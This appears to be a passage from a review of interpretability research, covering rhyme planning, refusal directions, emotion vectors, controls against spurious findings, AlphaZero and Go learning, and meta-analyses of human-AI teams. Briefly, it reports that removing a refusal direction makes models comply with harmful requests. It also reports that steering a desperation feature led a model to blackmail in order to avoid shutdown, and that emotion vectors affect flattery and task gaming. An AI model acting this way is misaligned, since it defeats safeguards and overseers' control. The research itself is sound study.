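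The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from these successes.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that outsiders can't reproduce the result because the model is proprietary and the method is technically complex. They used a simpler method, steering vectors, on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They built the vectors from 85 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds and added them at a single token. Without steering, one model followed a first line ending in "wing" with a second line ending "where true joy will sing". With a vector for rhymes on "-ight", it wrote "Soaring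 above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct one had without steering, and the researchers concluded that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reach a more cautious conclusion because they define planning more strictly. A plan must cause the model to write both the planned word and a lead-up that suits it. In their simplest task, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and needs "an" because the next word is "accountant". Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". Removing the features for the planned word made models that had chosen correctly worse at the task, and multiplying those features by five corrected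 many failures. Multiplying random features didn't help.

Their results for couplets are mostly negative. Steering at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. In the circuit they describe, the model writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, attention heads retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

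This circuit suggests another explanation for the steering results from Maar and colleagues. If a model looks up the rhyme sound only when it needs it, changing that sound in the first line will change the rhyme even if the model has no plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a related distinction between places where the rhyme can be decoded and places the model uses to produce it. Maar and colleagues have better evidence from a test in which they deleted the first line and the final word of unsteered couplets and asked each model to complete what was left. Every model restored the rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words lead towards it to some extent.

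*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for the line-break effect in four small open models and didn't find it. Strengthening a rhyme word changed the rhyme only when done at the last token before the rhyme. When Jacopin strengthened the word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and the rhyme stayed the same. In a further test without a transcoder, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

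Jacopin calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation. The models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the search for features could have missed a plan that doesn't directly promote a word. Still, the evidence for planning at the line break is strong only for Claude 3.5 Haiku and weak for other models.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that chat models' refusals, which span many subjects, depend largely on one direction. They computed this direction the same way as a steering vector. When they removed it throughout the model, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. They describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

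Later researchers found that this was too simple. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm is separate from refusing, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after someone has tricked it into complying. A monitor that reads the harm signal could therefore catch some cases where refusal fails.

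*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each kind has its own direction, and the directions for safety and content rules are more similar to one another than to the rest. But steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This may be because all the kinds share a core of features, found using an SAE, while other features affect the style of the refusal. The direction found in the 2024 experiment does provide a way to control refusal, but many people took "a single direction" to be a full description of the mechanism behind it.

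### Emotion concepts

Models sometimes write as if they were enthusiastic or frustrated. This could be shallow imitation of phrases or depend on something more abstract inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 stories about characters who experience it. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text, since these could reflect something other than emotion.

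The resulting vectors respond to situations, not just to emotional words. The researchers varied only the number in prompts such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the activations shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The researchers then tested whether the emotion vectors affect the model's choices. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then scored each activity with the Elo system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding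 "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's activation and the scores was a good predictor of the effect of adding that vector (r = 0.85). The researchers report that such vectors also influence how often the model resorts to blackmail, flatters users or games its tasks.

They call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the patterns don't imply that the model feels anything. They found no lasting internal state for the assistant's mood. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment. It is less clear how much the vectors matter in ordinary use, because in the preference experiment the researchers added vectors half as large as a typical activation, which is a large change. *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, considers it debatable whether such results can teach us about emotions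 in biological brains.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, warns that features with similar labels can have different effects. Researchers found several features related to desperation and strengthened each one while Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Only one feature led to blackmail, although the others looked similar. In another example, two features both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red". Suppressing the other didn't affect that answer, but changed the answer to a question about the code for green on a web page. To tell such features apart, the researchers looked at which later features each one strengthens. This information modestly improved Claude Opus 4.7's guesses about which feature would matter, from a score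 of 0.446 to 0.355, where 0 is perfect and random guessing would give 0.5.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions in its brain, because a standard analysis ran so many tests that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI. Saliency maps can still look plausible after someone randomises a network's weights, and probes can recover information from random networks. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also yield apparently interpretable features in random transformers (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

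The remedy is to run the whole analysis again on networks with the same design but random weights. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

and a small p means that chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 random networks, four that match the real one give p = 5/101, or about 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons* applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing at every layer, but did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The test measures what the trained layers add, so a layer can fail it and still contain the information. Much of that information is already present in the numbers that represent each word, and it remains after passing through random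 layers.

For another model, Pythia-160m, the researchers therefore kept the learned numbers that represent each word and randomised only the later layers. They wanted to know whether the model contains a map of the world, as an earlier study had suggested. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. The trained final layers did significantly better than random ones, which supports a weaker version of the earlier claim.

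Experiments that change activations need such controls too. Jacopin's rhyme features had their effect at the last token before the rhyme, but most randomly chosen features did too, so the location reveals little about rhyming. The size of the effect was more informative. In one model the rhyme feature raised its word's probability to 0.48, while no random feature raised its own word's probability above 0.000004. With random weights, the effect almost vanished.

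### Changes that work by another route

Researchers may correctly predict an intervention's effect but be wrong about its cause. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that changing activations can open "dormant pathways", connections that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues recount in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Such an explanation should be enough for a developer who only wants to suppress a behaviour, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know why the model behaved that way on a particular occasion.

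One control is to block the alternative routes. Hanna and Ameisen worried that their "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly, with no intermediate steps. When they strengthened it again while holding the model's other features fixed, the benefit largely disappeared. The effect therefore depended mostly on other features, apparently including those that promote "a" or "an". Researchers can use this control only if they suspect a specific alternative route. In Jacopin's experiment the route was easy to see from the text, because the injected word appeared immediately instead of at the end of the line.

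### Backup parts and rival explanations

When a researcher removes one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate and the behaviour doesn't change, which McGrath and colleagues called the "hydra effect". A researcher who removes one part at a time may then wrongly conclude that none of the parts matters.

*The Dead Salmons* works through the smallest possible case. A network receives an input of 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the network outputs 1 if either part is 1. Removing A changes nothing because B still works, and removing B changes nothing either. Three explanations fit the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly: it uses A, it uses B, or either one is enough. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, since the first two are equally simple and both wrong. Forcing a part to 1 does separate them:

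| Input and intervention | Network's output | "It uses A" predicts | "It uses B" predicts | "Either is enough" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing both parts at once would also reveal the backup. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which parts back each other up, and this may vary from one input to the next.

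Méloux and colleagues counted the competing explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and it computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduce this behaviour perfectly on their own. Each circuit allows, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute, for example whether a neuron stands for "and" or "or". This gives more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from just two candidate algorithms and looking for them in the network, and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly.

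The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when the network had to learn up to four tasks at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Language models may have fewer competing explanations than these toy networks because they do much more with their neurons. But the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. The many directions that control refusal look like a similar problem in language models.

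More varied interventions can only narrow the set of explanations that fit the results. Until only one remains, researchers should report all of them, as *The Dead Salmons* recommends. For controlling a model, any of these explanations may be enough if it keeps working on new inputs.

### Influence on other language research

Findings about mechanisms can also be valuable because other researchers build on them. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured this influence in natural language processing. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at the field's two main conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom don't work on interpretability or analysis, and sorted 585 influential or influenced papers by theme.

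Interpretability and analysis papers are well cited, mostly by work outside the subfield. A random one from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. In a survey, 133 respondents considered the work important. Most thought that progress over the previous five years would have been possible but slower without it. People who work in the subfield or read a lot of it rated its effect on progress lower than others did.

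Interpretability research has a mostly conceptual influence on other work. Among survey respondents outside the subfield, 60% said it gives them research ideas, 65% said it changes how they think about what models can do, and 59% said it helps them explain their own results. Other researchers cite the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, and less often for their methods. Many of these papers supplied vocabulary, such as the term "key-value memories" for certain layers. The engineering of large language models seems to benefit least, with 31% of respondents saying interpretability and analysis are not important for it. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield, 28 were not strongly influenced by any work within it.

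The subfield also has some practical influence. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from outside it that draw heavily on one of its ten most-cited papers, and more than a third of them propose a new method. But several of their examples didn't require anyone to look inside a model. For instance, new methods for reducing bias build on collections of stereotyped sentences that researchers use to test a model's behaviour. The study counts any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems, so we can't tell from it how much of the influence comes from studying models' internals. It also leaves out the machine-learning conferences and company blogs where much mechanistic work appears. PhD students made up 41% of the survey respondents, and only one respondent worked in industry without being a researcher.

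## Case studies of people learning about the world from a model's internals

Besides studying how language models plan rhymes or refuse requests, researchers examine networks hoping to learn about the subjects the networks were trained on. A program that beats every human at chess may have found patterns that no chess book contains. According to *Explainable AI* (2026), the representations inside scientific models "may reveal new principles" if researchers can extract them.

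People can't always learn something from a program that outperforms them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three possible sources of a program's advantage: computing power, new ways of reasoning with what people already know, and knowledge that people lack. People can't copy a program that wins by checking millions of positions a second, but the other two sources might be teachable. The researchers tested this on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

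*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* trained probes on AlphaZero's activations and could predict many human chess concepts from them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy drops to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or familiar ideas in a form that the probes miss.

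### Finding unnamed concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores how the game might continue. Each search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assume that the preferred line often follows a plan, and that the plan reflects a concept, which they represent as a direction in activation space. They look for a vector v that solves this problem:

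minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same step of a rejected line. The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small, as in an SAE, makes most entries of v zero, which keeps the concept simple. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin. If the plan is to prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality. They compare each preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different points, so fewer vectors fit by accident.

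Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require anyone to name the concept first. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

They then filtered the vectors, first by whether the concepts they represented could be taught. For each concept, they collected positions, called prototypes, in which the concept seemed to guide AlphaZero's plan. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. Students trained this way learned faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

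The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of either set:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

If the errors are 0.5 and 0.3, for example, the novelty is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than the human games do, but a grandmaster may still have had the idea before.

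### Testing the concepts on grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. They first tried to solve one set of puzzles unaided. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

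| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |

(The paper prints 6% for the fourth player, but the counts give about 9 points.) The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

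In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king so much that White can soon sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that would lose without the pawn advance. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards. The researchers describe the concept roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common.

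Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error, a measure of chance variation, of 0.12. This standard error looks too small, because the numbers of gains and losses they report imply one of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Chance would still not easily explain the average gain, but the margin would be much smaller.

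A bigger problem is that the researchers describe no control group. They assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with only four puzzles per concept, one set could easily have been harder. The players may also have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers consider this less likely because the players already search for such moves routinely, but they can't rule it out. They did run a control for the AI student, training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. No grandmaster studied random positions with AlphaZero's solutions, so nobody knows whether the concept vectors made any difference to what the players learned.

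The players saw chess positions, moves and continuations, all of which AlphaZero produces as output, but never a vector or a label for a concept. The analysis of AlphaZero's internals only determined which positions they studied.

### Go players who learned from outputs

Professional Go players have also learned from superhuman programs, without anyone analysing the programs' activations. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Leela, the first public program stronger than any human, was released in February 2017. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves from professional games played between 2015 and 2019. Before Leela's release, a player's average opening move reduced the probability of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards this loss shrank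 by 0.756 points, or about 30%. The rules forbid using programs during a match, so the players' own play must have improved. Choi and colleagues had no data on who had trained with a program, but younger players, who were probably more likely to do so, improved more.

Seeing a program's analysis, and not only its moves, seems to have helped the players improve. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. For a year and a half after Lee's defeat, players could study AlphaGo's games but could not query the program, and their moves barely improved. In October 2017 an open-source program, Leela Zero, appeared, followed by tools that show several candidate moves, the likely continuation of each and its estimated probability of winning. Players could also try out their ideas and see how the program would counter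 them. From then on, their first 50 moves improved markedly.

The study compares players who had access to the programs with players doing the military service required of South Korean men, who had little access. After the open-source release, players with access closed the gap to the program by 0.278 percentage points more than players in service (standard error 0.094). When only AlphaGo's games were available, the difference was 0.076 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Military service before AlphaGo had no such effect, so service itself probably doesn't explain the difference.

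The researchers conclude that players needed to see the AI's "reasoning process". But the tools display the results of a search, and players can use them without knowing anything about the network's activations. Players can also query the tools about their own games without limit, whereas AlphaGo gave them only a limited collection of finished games to study. They may have benefited as much from the amount of material and practice as from seeing continuations.

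*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that Go players could apply what they learned from superhuman programs to new positions, and did not simply memorise the programs' moves. The study examined 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, play improved even among the roughly 60% of moves that differ from the AI's first choice. It also improved between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game has reached a position the player has never seen, and directly after an opponent departed from the AI's recommendations.

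All of this evidence comes from observing players, and some changes in Go began before programs were as strong as professionals. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured a position's complexity by how strongly unsettled areas of the board depend on one another. Professionals now sustain more complexity than they used to. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, but the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals.

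A randomised experiment avoids this difficulty. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had 1,155 people choose paths through networks of rewards and penalties. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later. A learning program found it within five minutes. In 15 groups without the program, only one of 600 people discovered it. Another 15 groups began with five people and three copies of the program, followed by four generations made up only of people, who learned by watching players from the generation before. In 9 of these groups, people used the strategy in every later generation, and between 30% and 50% of them could also state it in writing. People had learned the strategy from the program's moves alone, but it is much easier to grasp than a grandmaster's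 plan.

### What the analysis of AlphaZero's internals added

Orgad and colleagues, who judge interpretability by the decisions it enables, count the AlphaZero study among the few results that are both concrete and well validated. The study provides evidence that people can learn from the selected puzzles. But the Go players and the participants in the reward experiment learned from outputs, so people don't always need to analyze a superhuman program's internals to learn from it.

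The AlphaZero study was distinctive because it found groups of positions that share an idea before anyone knew what the idea was. A Go player using Leela Zero has to notice such patterns alone, over thousands of positions. Ready-made groups could save much of this work, particularly in fields where experts can't spend eight hours a day with a program, though nobody has measured how much time they save.

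Researchers can now also look for concepts without using activations. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) have a language model propose chess ideas as short computer programs and keep those that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain a move, their method selects the ideas that distinguish the positions that follow the move from those that follow a weaker one. When asked directly, language models often give explanations such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which fit the examples but fail on similar positions. With the method, Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 29.6% on unseen positions, up from 3.1%.

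Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. Press and Golubev did not test whether anyone played better afterwards. However, unlike AlphaZero's vectors, their ideas come with readable definitions, such as a bishop trapped by its own pawns.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) sets out a suitable standard for such methods, which is that a system's explanations should make people better at new cases than they would become by studying examples on their own. For chess, researchers could randomly assign strong players to study puzzles chosen by concept vectors, equally hard puzzles chosen at random from AlphaZero's games, or puzzles grouped by a method that uses only outputs. If the first group did best on new puzzles after the same hours of study, the model's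 internals would have contributed to what the players learned.

A player can also find the right move for the wrong reason. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) therefore suggests asking people to predict whether a machine's concept applies to a new board position. The grandmasters only had to choose moves, so we can't tell from their scores whether they had grasped AlphaZero's concept or a similar one that also helped.

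### Proteins, blood samples and headlines

In a game, anyone can check a new idea by playing it out. Scientific models, however, learn from data that may be biased or incomplete, so researchers still have to check whether what they find in a model is true of the world. The examples below range from known facts that researchers rediscovered in a network to a new conjecture that mathematicians later proved.

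Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn to predict words. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou trained SAEs on one of them, ESM-2, and compared the features with a database of known protein properties. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known concepts, such as the places where other molecules bind. Far fewer single neurons did. In 2025 researchers used the same technique on Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and found features for viral DNA inside bacteria and for the parts of genes that code for proteins.

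Biologists already knew most of these facts, but rediscovering them shows that the models have learned some real biology and helps researchers check the method. Simon and Zou also used features to suggest entries missing from the database. Each suggestion is a new hypothesis about a particular protein, although the property itself is familiar and biologists can often find it by comparing sequences.

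In January 2026, the biotechnology company Prima Mente and Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposed the length of DNA fragments in the blood as a marker of Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente had trained a model to detect the disease from these fragments. When the companies analysed the model, they found that it relied heavily on fragment length, which researchers had not established as a marker of Alzheimer's. They then built a simple classifier around fragment length and reported that it generalised well to a separate group of patients. This supports the use of fragment length as a marker, but it shows only that fragment length and the disease occur together in those patients. Doctors would need larger studies by other groups before using it, and biologists would want to know why the lengths differ.

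Social scientists can use SAEs to look for patterns in text. Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues published a method for this, HypotheSAEs, in 2025, and Google DeepMind lists it as an example of extracting insights from large datasets. Suppose a news site wants to know why some headlines get more clicks. A language model first turns each headline into a list of numbers, and an SAE breaks these lists into features. A statistical procedure selects the features that best predict clicks. Another language model then reads headlines in which a selected feature is strong and writes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks". The researchers test the hypothesis on headlines they had set aside.

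Movva and colleagues compared their method with others, including some that simply ask a language model to propose hypotheses from examples. On real datasets, their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings and used a small fraction of the computation of recent methods based on language models. This is better evidence than the AlphaZero study that internals add something, because the other methods had the same texts. The findings are still correlations. Surprising headlines may get more clicks only because they are more common on popular subjects. An editor would have to add surprise to otherwise identical headlines to find out whether it causes the clicks.

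The clearest case of a finding confirmed independently of the model comes from mathematics. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians who study knots. They trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from geometric measurements, then used gradients to identify the three measurements that mattered most. The mathematicians turned this into a conjecture and found that their first version was false. They then corrected it and proved the result, which can be checked without trusting the network. A black-box method that scrambled one measurement at a time might have picked out the same three, so the case is better evidence for the value of explaining models in general than for that of examining their hidden layers.

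The Google DeepMind team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative and sometimes unexpected insights, but weak on completeness and precision. If so, it suits science well, because a scientist can use an imprecise hint as long as another method can test it. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) warns against stopping at the hint. It identifies no validated method for turning what models of structured data, such as tables or gene measurements, have captured into reliable explicit knowledge. It also asks researchers to distinguish whether an extracted rule describes the model correctly, whether it describes the process that produced the data, and whether it still holds when someone intervenes in that process. A rule extracted from the Alzheimer's classifier could describe the model correctly but fail the other two tests.

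### Can an opaque model provide understanding?

Philosophers disagree about how much scientists need to know about a model before it can help them understand the world. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity. She compares a network that recognises skin cancer from photographs with one that supposedly infers sexual orientation from faces. Both are equally hard to interpret, but doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the first network can add to their understanding. The second has no such support, and it may be responding to grooming or the angle of the camera. Sullivan thinks scientists need a general idea of what a model responds to, but don't need to know how it computes its answer.

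Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in the same year that this depends on what "understanding" means. In a weak sense, a doctor understands skin cancer better after learning that its appearance is enough to identify it. In a stronger sense, understanding something means being able to explain why it happens. Räz and Beisbart think that scientists can't get that kind of explanation from a network without understanding the network. Doctors can't say which properties of a mole matter if nobody knows which ones the network uses.

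In 2023, Eamon Duede distinguished how scientists find an idea from how they justify it. He argued that an opaque network can safely suggest ideas if scientists then support them by other means, as the mathematicians did with their proof. Its opacity becomes a problem when its output is the only evidence for an idea.

Sullivan is right that explaining a model doesn't by itself connect it to the world. Suppose that a hospital stored its Alzheimer's patients' blood for longer than everyone else's before processing it. That could change the mix of DNA fragments, and a perfectly faithful explanation would still show that the model relies on fragment length, even though the difference came from storage and not the disease. But even on her argument, interpretability can show researchers what to test. While the model was opaque, critics could only say that something about the samples might be misleading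 it. Once researchers know that it relies on fragment length, they can compare storage times, or process every sample the same way and see whether the difference remains.

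## Experiments on people who are given explanations

Researchers who learn that an Alzheimer's classifier relies on fragment length can spend a year checking whether the marker is real, but a doctor seeing a patient or a safety officer reviewing a queue of flagged conversations has only minutes to decide whether to accept an AI system's output. Supporters of interpretability expect explanations to improve these quick decisions. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people, mostly using feature attributions and other explanations of simple classifiers.

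### Augmentation and synergy

The usual experiment compares people who work alone, people who see an AI system's advice, and people who see the advice plus an explanation of it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under each condition. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction accounts for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the remaining 0.8 could easily be chance. Comparing only the first and last conditions would therefore overstate the benefit of the explanation.

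Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two ways in which an AI system can improve a result. In human augmentation, people with the system do better than people alone. In human–AI synergy, the combination does better than both the people alone and the AI alone. If H, A and T are the scores of the human, the AI and the team, then

augmentation = T − H

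synergy = T − max(H, A)

They illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same interface and the same level of AI accuracy for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

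The AI clearly helped people spot fake reviews, but they would have done even better by accepting all its answers. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that many studies show augmentation only because the AI was more accurate than the people, who could improve just by copying it. That raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, unless law or ethics requires it. Synergy is therefore the more informative measure for human oversight. If the AI is more accurate than the people and synergy is negative, they are overruling its correct answers more often than they are fixing its mistakes.

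To isolate the effect of the explanation, which neither measure does, researchers have to compare people who saw both the advice and the explanation with people who saw only the advice.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments measure different things, such as accuracy, speed or quality, researchers convert each result to a common scale. The scale used here, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation), slightly adjusted for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means the averages differ by 5 points.

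The 2024 meta-analysis covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies of classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed answers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents search for papers for it, extract the results and repeat the analysis as new studies appear. Its figures below come from the run of 26 October 2026.

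| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Comparison | Average g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| | | People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Haag | 4,589 participants | Explained advice against no help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| | 7,706 participants | Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
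| *AutoAnalysis* | 1,955 results from 420 papers | People with AI against people alone | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| | 171 of these results | People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

With both older classifiers and generative AI, people do better on average with AI help than without it, but the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. But in the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (synergy of 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, overseers will find it harder to add anything as AI systems become better at the task than they are.

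These averages are a poor guide to the effect in any particular hospital or company. In the 2024 analysis, chance does not account for 97.7% of the variation between results, so the true effect must differ a great deal between settings. About 85% of the results concern choices between fixed options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. People might do better if they handled only the parts of a task at which they outperform the AI, but only three of the experiments divided the work in advance.

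Haag's comparison with advice alone comes closest to measuring what explanations add. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.09 is a gain of less than one point. Even this may be too high, because gains were larger in studies that Haag graded as having a higher risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or from dropping participants after the fact. The average g was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average falls to 0.07 and the interval includes zero. Feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals (which show what change to the input would change the output) did not differ reliably from one another. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions.

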